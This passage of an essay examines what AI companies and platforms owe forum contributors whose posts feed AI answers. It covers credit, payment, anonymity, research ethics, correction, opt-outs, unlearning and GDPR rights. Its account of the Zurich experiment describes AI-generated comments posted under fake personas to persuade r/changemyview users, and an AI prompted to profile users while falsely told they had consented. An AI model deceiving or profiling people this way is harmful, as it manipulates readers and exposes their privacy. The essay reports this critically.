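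Another reply is that each post adds almost nothing. Reddit told investors in 2026 that its communities produce as much new content every month as the whole of Wikipedia, and removing one comment from the training text would not make a model worse. This is a reason to make each person's share small, as the estimate of 0.6 cents already suggests, but not to deny payment altogether. A choir of 200 earns its fee even though it would sound the same without any one of its altos. The reply is also much weaker for retrieval, because when an answer takes its fix for a knocking boiler from a single post, that post supplies nearly all of the answer's value.

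Payment might also discourage giving. Richard Titmuss made the best-known version of this argument in *The Gift Relationship* (1970), warning that paying for blood would weaken people's willingness to donate it. In a Swedish experiment published in 2008, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson offered some people a small payment for becoming blood donors. The offer cut the number of women willing to become donors by almost half but had no significant effect among men. When people could give the payment to charity instead, the drop disappeared.

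Forum advice differs from donated blood, but paying for posts could also easily do damage. It would encourage people to write more than they know, and forums already have trouble with companies that plant advice to sell supplements. This is a good reason not to pay by the post, but the platform may still owe contributors something. It could fund something the forum needs, just as a village can buy a new pump for volunteer firefighters who would be insulted by wages.

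The case for paying every contributor is weak, because each would receive a tiny sum and most posted for reasons other than money. There is a better case for spending some of the money on the communities that produced the posts, and for crediting the plumber.

### Contributors who are hidden, dead or were children

If the woman with the sleeping pills wants to stay unknown, crediting her personally, even by her handle, would make her less anonymous. An answer can still attribute its advice to someone who went through this, without identifying her. Paying her would require her name and probably a bank account, so Reddit would have to learn who she is even if nobody else did. Spending the money on the forum instead would avoid this. An answer should report her post accurately even if she stays anonymous.

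A contributor who has died no longer needs protection from angry readers and can't enjoy recognition. The US research rules that Bruckman discusses define a human subject as a living individual, so they don't protect the dead. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong the dead, but most people think it matters to credit a dead inventor correctly. The plumber's daughter might be proud to see his handle beside the cure. Anonymity can matter after death mainly because of the living. If he also wrote about his wife's drinking, she still has a strong reason not to want that handle linked to his real name. Any copyright would normally pass to his heirs, and they could argue for his share of the money, though finding them would cost far more than the share is worth.

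Someone who posted as a child has the strongest claim to anonymity. A girl of 13 writes on a forum about hurting herself and what helped her stop. At 25 she has a job and colleagues, and she hasn't thought about the post in years. The post may contain good advice, but she was too young to judge what it would mean to leave it public permanently. When Bruckman wrote about an educational site for children aged 8 to 13, she changed their names and left out sensitive facts, such as one girl's reasons for being taught at home, even though these would have improved the account.

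People who posted as children have the same claim to credit and payment as those who posted as adults. A boy of 14 who wrote the best guide to a difficult game may want his handle on it as much as the plumber does, and a child's work can be worth as much as an adult's. But an AI system usually can't tell from a handle how old someone was. A mistake about age is unlikely to matter much in advice on games or boilers, but an answer about self-harm should leave out the handle unless the contributor, as an adult, has asked for it to be included.

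## What research ethics for online communities requires

An academic who wanted to quote the girl's old post about hurting herself would face questions that AI companies rarely have to answer. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about what they owe people whose public posts they study. They often take those posts from the same subreddits as AI companies, usually without asking, so their conclusions are a useful guide to what the companies owe.

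### Why review boards exempt public posts

In the United States, research on people normally needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that examines a study before it begins. Congress created the system in 1974, after the public learned that doctors in the Tuskegee study had withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Five years later, the Belmont Report set out the three principles behind it. Respect for persons usually means asking people before studying them, beneficence means keeping risks low and benefits high, and justice means that those who bear the burdens of research should share in its benefits.

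Institutional review boards oversee only research on human subjects. Under federal rules, a study has human subjects if the researcher intervenes in living people's lives, interacts with them, or obtains private information that identifies them. Someone who reads a public thread does none of these things. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) draws on Reddit posts about teenagers' reliance on AI companions, and some of the posts disclosed self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The review process determined that the study had no human subjects because the posts were public and the researchers had no direct contact with the users.

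The exemption has a sensible purpose, since one more reader adds little risk to a post anyone can already read, and a historian shouldn't need a committee's permission to look through old newspapers. But software can do more with posts than a reader can, such as combining hundreds of harmless comments to infer where their writer lives or how she votes. According to Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), in *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford argue that data science is often research about people even when the law doesn't count it as such, so the exemption rests on an outdated assumption.

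Pennekamp and colleagues cite a study of staff at 59 American ethics boards that found no consensus on which social media research needs review and which is exempt. An exemption can also end ethical discussion too early. In *The ethics of publicly available data research*, Gliniecka observes that some researchers go straight to collecting data once they have an exemption, though sometimes because they lack clear guidelines rather than because they are careless.

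### What internet researchers ask of each other

The Association of Internet Researchers, an academic society, published ethics guidelines in 2002 and revised them in 2012 and 2020. It first told researchers to judge each case rather than follow fixed rules. In 2012 it added that researchers owe more to people who are more vulnerable, so the girl's post would need more care than the plumber's guide to boilers. It also advised researchers to ask whether a study could harm or identify someone, instead of relying on the legal definition of a human subject.

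The 2012 guidelines rejected the idea that everything is either public or private, because people who speak in public places still have expectations about where their words will go. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the underlying idea contextual integrity, meaning that information should travel in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. A man who mentions his hernia at his allotment expects the other gardeners to hear about it, but he doesn't expect his employer to.

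The 2020 version deals with large datasets and machine learning. Its guidance for researchers who want to use an existing collection is to ask whether it is open for research, whether people's original consent covers the new use, and whether those people could conceivably object. Somebody could conceivably object to almost anything, so the last question works better as a reason to find out what people think than as a veto.

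*A Private Conversation in a Public Place* compares online support groups with ones that meet in person. Most scholars would condemn a researcher who secretly joined a meeting to take notes, yet many do much the same online because the posts are public. The comparison isn't exact, since members of an open forum know that strangers may be reading, though they probably picture strangers with the same illness rather than a research team.

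Even people who publish deliberately may not know how much they have made public. Pennekamp and colleagues discuss scientists who post papers under their own names on a public server, which also releases the source files. Many don't realise that these files can contain their private comments to one another, and they have few ways to remove anything from the server. The paper concludes that researchers should treat public availability as the starting point for ethical reasoning and avoid making exposed information more conspicuous.

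### What researchers do with Reddit posts

Researchers have been slow to follow this advice. Pennekamp and colleagues cite a review of 727 Reddit studies, of which 13.9% mentioned any ethics review, mostly to record an exemption, and 6.1% mentioned consent. More than a quarter quoted users word for word, and 9.4% printed identifiable usernames.

In *Remember the Human*, Fiesler, Zimmer and colleagues (2024) reviewed 134 papers that used Reddit data and discussed ethics. They recorded which problems the researchers raised and what they had done differently for ethical reasons, then used the gaps to make recommendations. Since every paper in the sample discussed ethics, the review is better evidence of what conscientious researchers worry about than of how common such researchers are. One recommendation was to consider harms and benefits to a whole community as well as to individuals, and *Value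 Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) adopted it for its own study of Reddit posts.

Some recent studies take considerable care to protect posters even when no ethics board requires it. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of how people with attention disorders manage their time, did not count as human subjects research. Its researchers still left out posts that users had deleted or moderators had removed. They gave only overall figures for each theme, paraphrased every excerpt, and checked that a search engine could not trace the paraphrase to the original post.

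### What contributors expect

For *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018), Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, and Nicholas Proferes asked Twitter users how they felt about research that uses tweets. They recruited people in July 2016 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks. Of the 368 who gave usable answers, the analysis covers the 268 whose main Twitter account was public.

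Nearly two-thirds (61.2%) hadn't known that researchers used tweets, and 64.9% thought researchers shouldn't do so without permission. But if a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53.4% would agree and only 13.8% would refuse, while the others said it would depend. Many people who would gladly say yes apparently still want someone to ask them. Their comfort also varied a great deal with the details:

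| If a study used one of their tweets and... | Somewhat or very uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| nobody ever told them | 66.8% |
| they had since deleted it | 63.8% |
| the paper quoted it with their handle | 55.9% |
| it was one of a few dozen tweets | 46.8% |
| a person read it | 37.3% |
| the paper quoted it anonymously | 25.8% |
| it was one of millions of tweets | 21.3% |
| only a computer program read it | 16.9% |

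Judging by these figures, contributors would mind being quoted by handle in an AI answer much more than having their posts absorbed into a model, which resembles the last two cases in the table. But the respondents answered in 2016 and probably didn't imagine a program using tweets to advise strangers. They were also paid online workers thinking about university research, which may have seemed more worthwhile to them than a commercial product.

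More recent studies suggest that people do mind AI training. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) interviewed creative workers, almost all of whom wanted companies to ask before training models on their work. They also wanted enough notice to think it over. According to *FicSim* (2025), an Authors Guild survey found that 96% of authors opposed training on their work without explicit consent. These people have more at stake than most forum members, because a model might compete with them for paid work.

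*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) is closer to the case of forum advice because it classified comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a subreddit for people who run language models on their own computers. One commenter described AI companies' scraping as "looting the commons". Another reasoned that since Reddit was free, its users were the product. Only ten comments were about the value of people's data labour and six about trading data for use of the platform, so they illustrate the range of opinion but can't show how common each view is.

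*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 217 people and interviews with 11 users of sites such as Reddit, Stack Exchange and the Chinese site Zhihu. Participants increasingly used AI for convenience but went back to the communities for complicated questions or when trust mattered. Their attitudes to AI were polarised. The researchers suspect that more active members favour stricter rules and labels, or even a ban, while people who mostly read are happier to let the sites and AI compete. If so, the people who supply most of the advice are the most likely to object to what AI companies do with it, and a survey of ordinary visitors would not show this.

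People can have unreasonable expectations, such as being paid whenever a friend repeats their joke, so their expectations don't settle what they are owed. But these studies weaken the claim that people who post in public have accepted whatever follows, since many of them evidently don't think they have.

### Harm to a community

A study can damage a community while doing little harm to any one member. Computer scientists at the University of Minnesota sent the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system proposed changes with hidden flaws, to see whether the volunteers would catch them. No maintainer lost much time, but they all had to wonder whether the next contribution from a university was genuine. The university's review board exempted the study because it targeted the community's process and not any individual. In *Do Know Harm*, Chancellor, Konstan and colleagues (2024) use the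 case to argue that researchers also have to consider the communities they study.

Researchers from the same university later asked communities what they wanted. For *Beyond the Individual*, Zent, Yong and colleagues (2025) held nine online workshops with 64 people from Wikipedia, the history forum r/AskHistorians, the recovery site InTheRooms and CaringBridge, where patients and families write about an illness. They had planned to include Linux, but a partner there advised against it because of the earlier study.

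The participants judged research largely by whether it helped or hindered their community's purpose. All four communities opposed deception, which review boards often allow when the risk to individuals is low. They also worried about small burdens that add up, such as repeated surveys of the same few volunteers. On CaringBridge, people feared that if researchers copied their journals, members would become less open about their health, which could happen even if the researchers quoted every patient accurately.

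Zent and colleagues used the workshops to develop FACTORS, a framework that gives researchers and communities four tasks. Researchers should learn a community's norms before they begin. Somebody, often a moderator, should watch over its "bright lines", the rules that nobody may break. The research should give something useful back, in a form that members can read, and it should not use up the volunteers' time and goodwill. The participants relied on a few organisers as guardians for much of this, which is a lot of work. Wikipedia once had a committee to screen research proposals, but it collapsed because the proposals were too many and too varied.

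The framework has limits that matter for AI. All four communities had experience with research and were willing to cooperate. The researchers intend the framework for well-meaning projects that share a community's values, and say it is less suited to cases where interests fundamentally conflict. An AI company's interests may conflict with a forum's in this way, since people satisfied with the company's answer have less reason to visit the forum.

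Some evidence suggests that AI is already affecting forums in this way. Pang and colleagues report that monthly new questions on Stack Overflow fell from 108,563 in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to 25,566 in December 2024. They describe AI as speeding up a decline that also had other causes. A study they cite found a decline on Stack Overflow but not in Reddit's communities for software developers, and attributed the difference to Reddit's stronger social ties.

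A forum isn't wronged simply by losing visitors to a better product, just as a baker isn't wronged when a competitor opens across the street. But the new baker doesn't need the older one's work to make bread, whereas an AI answer may depend on the forum it draws readers away from.

AI can also create extra work for forums. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) analysed 337 discussions from a Chinese forum for people with lymphoma and their carers, in which members mentioned using AI tools. About one in six of those who brought AI into a thread felt overwhelmed by what it had told them. Other members seldom checked the AI's claims one by one; they attended to the frightened person and treated the AI's answer as one opinion among several. The study didn't measure how much time this took, but the work is unpaid, and AI companies benefit from having someone else do it.

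### The Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In April 2025 its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-generated comments there for several months, using multiple accounts, to test how well language models could change people's minds. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reported that the accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

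To make their replies more persuasive, the researchers also used a separate AI model to guess each recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed the instructions for this model, which stated that the users had given informed consent, although nobody had asked them, and that the model need not worry about privacy.

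The researchers said in their defence that revealing the use of AI would have made the study impossible and that they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but thought the subject was important enough to justify doing so. Their defence has some merit, because people with worse motives can run the same kind of campaign and society needs to know how well it works. But the researchers could have invited members to join a study in which some comments might come from AI, without saying which. They could also have asked the moderators, who regularly help with research.

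The moderators objected mainly that nobody had consulted them and that the researchers had manipulated members instead of observing them. Sarah Gilbert added that members might stop trusting that they were arguing with people, and without that trust the forum could hardly function. Reddit's Ben Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing legal demands against the university and the researchers.

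The university's ethics committee had warned that the study was exceptionally challenging. It had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university at first maintained that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate, though it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers then decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult communities before experiments.

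The experiment wronged people mainly as readers, by deceiving them about who was talking to them. A clearly labeled AI answer doesn't do that. The same people have a smaller complaint as writers, because the researchers turned years of their posts into profiles to use in arguing against them. That complaint would apply to any AI product that did the same.

Earlier that year, OpenAI had used posts from r/changemyview to test how persuasive its models were. The moderators pointed out that the company had worked from a downloaded copy, without experimenting on anyone. They evidently weren't outraged by every use of posts without permission, though one forum's moderators can't speak for all contributors.

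Outsiders should give a community's rules some weight, even when they think they have a good reason to break them, because members rely on those rules when they decide what to write. For example, r/AskHistorians has banned AI submissions, according to Pang and colleagues. If a platform put AI answers under the threads of such a forum, as Reddit did on the Family Medicine subreddit, readers would see the kind of content its members had agreed to keep out.

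### Simulated research participants

Some researchers and companies now use language models in place of the people they want to study. In 2023, a startup called Synthetic Users offered user research "without the users". The model answers questions as, for example, a teacher or a patient, drawing on what it learned from people's writing.

For *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) had 19 researchers interview a language model in place of a human participant. Each brought an interview transcript from a recent study and described the participant to the model before interviewing it. At first the researchers were surprised by how closely the model's stories resembled those they had heard from people, but over several exchanges they noticed that its answers lacked depth and context. They also objected that the method "forecloses" participants' consent and agency.

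Suppose a woman has posted on a forum about coming off sleeping pills over eight months. A researcher asks to interview her and she declines, so he tells a model to play a woman with the same history and writes up its replies. In an interview, she could have refused a question, corrected him or withdrawn afterwards. The simulation lets him go ahead despite her refusal, and her old posts may have helped train the model.

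This argument is fairly weak when applied to her own posts, because absorption leaves only a faint trace of them and the character isn't her. It is much stronger when applied to people in her position. If a drug company uses simulated patients to decide what a leaflet should say, no actual patient has had a chance to object. Kapania and colleagues also cite research in which models misrepresented particular groups and made their members sound too much alike, so real patients could have good reasons to object. A simulation is less troubling when researchers use it only to practise their questions before speaking to people.

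### The argument that AI products have the same duties

An AI company uses the same posts as a researcher and can expose the same people. It may reach millions of readers, whereas a journal article might reach a few hundred. A researcher publishes findings for others to check and build on, while a company mainly sells a service. If a researcher has to take care with the girl's post, it is hard to see why a company should need to take less.

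When Goyal and colleagues studied Reddit Answers, they reported their results mainly as totals, to avoid exposing individual users more than necessary. The product itself quotes those users and links to their comments, and far more people will read it than will read the paper.

The claim about public benefit is the weakest part of the argument. An AI answer that persuades a parent to take a feverish newborn to hospital does more obvious good than many journal articles. Still, that benefit depends partly on people continuing to write in public, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) quotes the researcher Kyle Lo as saying that owners of useful content now have reasons to "lock up their materials". The argument holds without the claim, because a product that puts the girl at the same risk as a study calls for the same care, even if it does as much good.

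### A product is not research

Companies can reply that these duties apply only to research. Legally they are right. US rules define research as a systematic investigation meant to produce generalizable knowledge, and a company that answers questions about boilers isn't conducting one. Many of the rules also bind only institutions that receive federal money.

Most of the duties in research ethics depend on what happens to the people involved, whether or not the activity is called research. A doctor needs a patient's permission to put a photograph of his rash in a textbook. She needs it just as much to use the photograph in an advertisement, even though an advertisement isn't research.

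The objection does succeed against one duty, the duty to get approval from a review board. Boards examine studies in advance because researchers may expose people to risk to learn something. An AI system that fetches the woman's post isn't experimenting on her, so no committee needs to approve each answer. A company that secretly tested persuasive comments on a live forum would be running an experiment, and should have to meet the standard that the Zurich researchers didn't.

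### Consent at this scale is impossible

Reddit holds billions of posts, many by people nobody can now reach. Academics have the same difficulty with much smaller collections. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) drew its 1,628 posts about young people's AI companions from more than 3.2 million in eight subreddits. If researchers don't have to ask permission from everyone whose posts they analyse, it would be inconsistent to require AI companies to do so.

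Even when AI companies and platforms can't ask every forum user for permission, they may still need to ask some. A film crew in a street market can't get a signature from every shopper, but it puts up a notice, avoids showing children's faces, and asks anyone it will film at length. Similarly, AI companies and platforms could tell users clearly how their posts will be used, let them opt out, and ask permission when a product relies heavily on a few people. *FicSim*, a collection of fan fiction for testing language models, contacted every author individually, promised not to train models on the stories, and explained how authors could withdraw.

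Communities might also decide together. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes consent assemblies, in which users and non-users learn about a planned use of data, discuss it and vote on behalf of everyone affected. In one scenario, an assembly refuses to let a company train models on old photographs because the people who uploaded them couldn't have foreseen this use. An assembly could reasonably decide whether a health forum should supply AI answers. It would be less able to consent for the girl who wrote about self-harm, because the majority's willingness to be quoted doesn't remove her reasons for objecting.

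### Newspapers quote posts freely

Reporters often quote public posts without asking, and a free press would suffer if they couldn't. A minister who insults nurses on a forum shouldn't be able to stop a newspaper from printing it. This is a good reason not to apply the strictest research practices to everyone. If AI companies had to disguise every contributor, for example, a plumber who posted a boiler fix would never get credit for it.

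But newspapers have duties too. Press codes commonly call for special care with children and with people in grief or shock. A named editor can print a correction. A reporter who quotes an unknown person has usually decided that the post matters to a story. Readers would think badly of a paper that filled a daily advice page with lines from a cancer support group, chosen by a machine and never checked with anyone. The comparison with newspapers therefore supports quotation, but it also gives AI companies reasons to be careful about whom they quote and to correct their mistakes.

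### The duties that carry over

The duty to take more care with more vulnerable people applies to AI products almost unchanged. When a post is about self-harm or addiction, a system can leave out the poster's username and use the information without quoting the post. When this makes an answer harder to verify, the company should look for a medical source that supports the same advice.

Companies should also respect deletions, as *r/ADHD* did. That study also paraphrased everything, a precaution that suits a support forum better than a repairs forum, where people may want their names on their work. Before launching a feature that depends on people's posts, companies should ask some of the contributors, through surveys or meetings, whether they object to the new use.

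Duties to communities carry over in a more limited form. A forum can't stop people elsewhere from repeating what they read there, so its moderators have no general veto over AI answers. But they have a strong claim to decide whether AI answers appear on the forum's own pages, because those answers affect what members built and moderators have to deal with the results. Moderators should also be able to report an answer that misrepresents the forum and get a reply. A company that regularly draws on a forum should give something back, as Zent and colleagues ask of researchers, even if only a regular account of which threads its answers used and what readers complained about.

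## Who owes contributors what

When an AI answer draws on a forum post, several parties may owe the contributor something: the developer whose system writes the answer, the platform that supplied the post, the volunteers who moderate the forum, and the person who decides what to do with the advice. They may owe it because they distorted her words, made money from them, promised her something, or could easily have prevented a mistake.

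### Developers, platforms, moderators and users

The developer usually bears the most responsibility because its system left the doctor out of the woman's story about her sleeping pills, it earns money from the product, and only it can test or change the system. Whoever changes a claim is responsible for the new version, so the developer owes her an accurate report, and a correction when the report is wrong. It owes her this even if it scraped the post and never signed a contract with anyone.

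A platform that only licenses posts hasn't distorted them, so its duties come from the money it takes and the promises it makes, such as Reddit's promise that licensees will honour deletions. It is also the only party that can reach both the contributor, through her account, and the AI company, through a contract that Reddit says gives it some control over presentation. It should therefore pass contributors' complaints to the company. A platform that runs its own AI product, as Reddit does with Reddit Answers, also has the developer's duties.

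Moderators neither write AI answers nor earn anything from them. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 5% of Reddit's content, compared with 16% of the internet as a whole, and gives moderators part of the credit for the lower share. Gilbert, who is a moderator herself, calls the job of keeping communities human "as grueling as it is fraught". It would be unfair to make the same volunteers supervise other companies' products. They owe contributors the same thing they did before AI answers existed, which is fair enforcement of the forum's rules.

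The person who asks the AI for advice benefits from the post but usually can't tell that a warning is missing. He owes the contributor very little. He shouldn't send her abuse if the advice disappoints him, and if he repeats her story to others, he shouldn't make it sound more certain than the answer did.

Several parties can have the same duty. If two lifeguards see a swimmer go under, each has a duty to rescue her until one of them does, even if the other is closer. Similarly, Reddit has nothing left to do if Google restores the mention of the doctor to its answer, but if Google ignores the complaint, Reddit has to press it, because Reddit took Google's money for the post.

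The woman also shouldn't have to work out which company made the mistake. When a new sofa arrives with a broken leg, the customer complains to the shop, and the shop and the delivery company settle who pays. The platform is the natural place for her to complain because she already has an account there. If the AI company scraped the post, it has no contract with the platform, so it should accept her complaint directly.

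### Warnings, dates and jokes

Dates are the easiest thing to keep. Every forum post has one, and a developer that retrieves the post can print it.

Qualifications are harder, because an answer can't repeat everything. A reasonable rule is to keep any condition that could change the outcome if a reader ignored it. This rule would keep the eight months and the doctor, but not a remark that she drank camomile tea in the evenings. A developer can have a second model check each draft against the full post for missing conditions, which makes every answer somewhat slower and more expensive.

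Such a check cannot restore a warning that the system never retrieved. Goyal and colleagues found that when Reddit Answers retrieved the same posts twice for a question from one of the larger communities, its two answers were nearly identical 90% of the time. Most of the variation therefore came from which posts it retrieved, not from how it wrote the answer. The feature also almost never uses official notices. Compared with otherwise similar comments in the same thread, comments that a moderator had marked as official had about one hundredth the odds of being selected, and pinned comments had about one twentieth.

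Many pinned notices only remind people of the rules, so ignoring them is often sensible. But a health forum may pin a warning never to stop certain pills suddenly, which is the comment a reader most needs. Developers could fix much of this by always fetching a thread's pinned notices and the replies to any comment they use. If a pharmacist had corrected a joke, for example, the model would then receive the correction along with the joke.

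The replies to a comment are also the best clue that it is a joke. A system will still miss some jokes, so on medical questions it should leave out any tip that has no support outside the one comment. A wrong guess then does little harm, because a reader who never sees a joke about flushing pills loses nothing he needed.

Minority views need more care. Goyal and colleagues found that selected comments were about one-sixth as likely as the rest to carry Reddit's "controversial" flag, which marks comments that divide voters. An AI system should tell readers when forum members disagreed and roughly how many took each side. But the count shouldn't decide a medical question, because votes are fair evidence of people's preferences and poor evidence of whether a pill causes seizures. A pharmacist who is outnumbered may still be right. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to distinguish established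 fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and to state when a conclusion would no longer hold.

### Links, notice and correction

A link lets readers check the answer, and it should normally lead to the whole thread so that they see the corrections too. But few readers follow links, and Reddit's move to a "logged-in only experience" (Gach 2026, *AI Is Forcing Reddit To Get Way Worse*) may discourage more of them. A company must therefore put any vital warning in the answer itself.

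When an AI answer retrieves and quotes a forum post, telling the contributor is practical. The AI company knows which posts it displayed, because it printed the links. It could send the list to the platform, which could notify the contributor through her account, much as it does when someone replies to her. A popular comment might appear in thousands of answers, so a weekly message with a sample of the wording would be enough. The wording matters because the woman would notice at once that the answer no longer mentioned the doctor, whereas nobody at the company would.

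Notice can be unwelcome. Someone who stopped taking pills years ago may not want a weekly reminder of it. The first message could ask whether she would like to see how AI answers use her posts, and let her refuse all further messages. Notice also can't reach people who have abandoned their accounts, and there is no list of AI answers to send for posts that a model learned from in training.

A developer can't correct a false attribution by editing one answer, because the system writes a new answer each time. Suppose an answer claims that the pharmacist recommended flushing the pills. The developer has to record that the pharmacist's post doesn't support this claim, make the system consult that record, and then test it by asking the question many times in different words. One correct answer is weak evidence that the correction worked, because repeated questions often bring up different posts.

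A company should also warn people who have already received a dangerous answer, if it still has their conversations and can contact them, as car makers do when they recall a model with faulty brakes. Minor errors don't require a warning. A contributor should be able to prove that a post is hers by replying from the account she used to post it. Requiring a passport would force her to give up her anonymity to get the answer corrected.

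### Letting forums opt out

After Reddit Answers suggested heroin and kratom, the healthcare worker who reported the problem asked Reddit to disable the feature in medical and mental health communities or let their moderators opt out, according to the post that Slashdot reproduces. Reddit changed where the answers appeared and promised to "continue to tweak".

Reddit could clearly have let moderators turn off AI answers, since it gave them that choice with another feature. In March 2026, it began showing smaller communities in the feeds of larger, related ones, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that moderators could opt out in their settings. Several moderators objected that Reddit should have asked them first. For most forums, having to opt out is a minor irritation. But on a forum where people discuss overdoses, a bad AI answer can do harm before any moderator finds the setting, so AI answers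 should stay off until the moderators turn them on.

A forum may also want to keep its posts out of answers that appear elsewhere. Moderators have no right to stop everyone else from repeating what is on a public page. But Reddit chooses which posts to sell, and it already leaves private and adult communities out of its own AI search. It could let health and support forums opt out of both that feature and the licences. This would limit Reddit's business without restricting anyone's speech. Moderators should consult members before opting out, since the pharmacist might want his warning to reach as many people as possible.

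Opting out doesn't bind scrapers or change models that have already learned from the forum. It could even make AI answers worse if careful forums leave and careless ones stay. That risk gives AI companies a good reason to treat health forums well enough that they don't want to leave, but it doesn't justify denying them the choice.

### What developers can remove from a trained model

When a company learns that a contributor has deleted a post, it should stop retrieving the post and delete any stored copies so that future models aren't trained on it. These steps don't change models already trained on the post.

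The only sure way to remove a post's influence is to retrain the model without that post. *Unlearning What Matters (2026)* calls this the gold standard but says it is far too expensive for modern language models. Researchers have therefore developed approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, which alter the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain text.

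A common way to make a model unlearn a passage is to partly reverse its training. Developers adjust the model's numbers to make the passage's words less probable, while also training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. If the adjustment is too small, the passage stays in the model, but if it is too large, the model also starts to lose information it should keep.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction (2026)* addresses when to stop unlearning. Its method measures how strongly the model still prefers the word it is meant to forget over plausible replacements, and stops once that preference has fallen far enough. Its results suggest that larger models keep more of their abilities after unlearning, without systematically remembering more of what they were meant to forget.

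A model can seem to have forgotten more than it has. In 2023 two researchers tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, but later analyses found traces of them. A standard test called TOFU avoids some of this difficulty by using invented authors. Researchers teach a model facts about these authors, make it unlearn some of those facts, and compare it with a model that never saw the unlearned ones.

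*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs (2026)* used TOFU to compare several methods on how thoroughly the model forgot, how well it kept its other abilities, whether it leaked signs of the removed data, and whether anyone could audit the removal. None did well on all four. Auditing matters to a contributor because she otherwise has only the company's word that her post is gone. Part of the paper's own solution generates possible text while the model is answering and rejects some of it. This can protect her from exposure, but it controls what the model reveals rather than removing everything it learned.

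These methods also require a list of what to forget. As *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned (2026)* points out, developers often disclose little or nothing of the text they trained on, so outsiders may be unable to draw up the list. Even the developer may have trouble, because other people quote forum posts, other sites copy them, and some copies no longer show the poster's username.

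Perfect unlearning would change little for the woman with the sleeping pills, because thousands of people have written about tapering slowly and a model that had never seen her post would give nearly the same advice. Unlearning would matter much more if the model could recite her story or connect it with her name. Current methods are designed for that kind of distinctive content. In that case, the developer should remove her story as well as it can, block it from answers in the meantime, and tell her which of the two it has done. Retraining a whole model because one person deleted an ordinary comment would be disproportionate, but leaving the comment out of the next model takes little effort.

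### European rights to accuracy and erasure

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes some of these claims legal rights. It covers personal data, meaning information about a living person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. It applies to companies established in the EU and to many outside it that offer services to people there.

A handle can count as personal data if anyone has means they are reasonably likely to use to identify the person behind it. Reddit often has the user's email address and connection records, so a handle will usually be personal data for Reddit. It may not be for an AI company that receives only the handle. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that data under a pseudonym isn't automatically personal for every recipient, because that depends on whether the recipient can realistically identify the person.

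In practice, this will seldom exempt an AI company. Years of posts under one handle may mention a job, a town and a child's school, and many people use the same handle on other sites, but a handle created for a single comment about a boiler may identify nobody. "Some users stopped gradually" almost certainly isn't personal data about the woman, unless a link beside it leads to an account somebody could trace to her.

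Under the right to accuracy, a company must keep personal data correct for the purpose it serves and fix mistakes when the person asks. People can also have incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. This right fits the woman's complaint well if an answer names her handle and reports that she simply stopped her pills, because leaving out the eight months makes the report incomplete.

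The right to correct personal data lets contributors fix a false record of what they said, but it doesn't let them change what they said because it was unwise. In a 2017 case about an Irish trainee accountant, the Court of Justice held that his exam answers were his personal data but that he couldn't use this right to correct wrong answers afterwards. Likewise, a contributor who posted "just stop" can't make a company report that he recommended tapering.

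A trained model is harder to correct than a record. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT kept giving a false date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about him but couldn't correct the date. A system can do better when it looks facts up before answering.

Article 17 gives people a right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten. It applies, for example, when a company no longer needs the data, when someone withdraws the consent the company relied on, or when someone objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue. It also covers data that an online service collected from a child with consent, which could help the woman who wrote about self-harm at 13. A platform that has passed the data on must tell the recipients about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate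 effort. Reddit's automatic deletion notices do much the same.

Erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. Whether it applies to data inside a trained model is also partly unsettled. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. The developer has to show that people are very unlikely to get the data out of it. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality (2026)* names Article 17 and a similar Californian law among the reasons researchers work on unlearning. Unlearning methods can't yet fully meet the demand that the law has in effect created.

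### Rare experiences

Developers could avoid much trouble by leaving out every risky post, but this would also silence people whose experience is unusual. Suppose a man's skin burns for weeks each time he lowers his dose. His doctor has never heard of this, and only three other people on the forum describe it. If AI answers include only what official guidance mentions, the next patient with this symptom will conclude that nobody else has it.

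Such people are at a disadvantage before any safety filter applies. Goyal and colleagues found that when questions came from smaller communities, about two-thirds of the posts Reddit Answers retrieved came from larger ones.

It helps to separate what happened to someone from what they recommend. An answer can report that four forum members described burning skin while cutting down on their pills, add that this doesn't prove the pills caused it, and suggest telling a doctor. If one of the four treated it with a relative's leftover medicine, the answer can leave that out. All four accounts of the symptom then stay in the record, and the reader has no dangerous treatment to copy. This won't satisfy a contributor who considers the medicine the whole point of his post, but he has no right to have a company pass on his recommendation.

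### People who can't answer a request for consent

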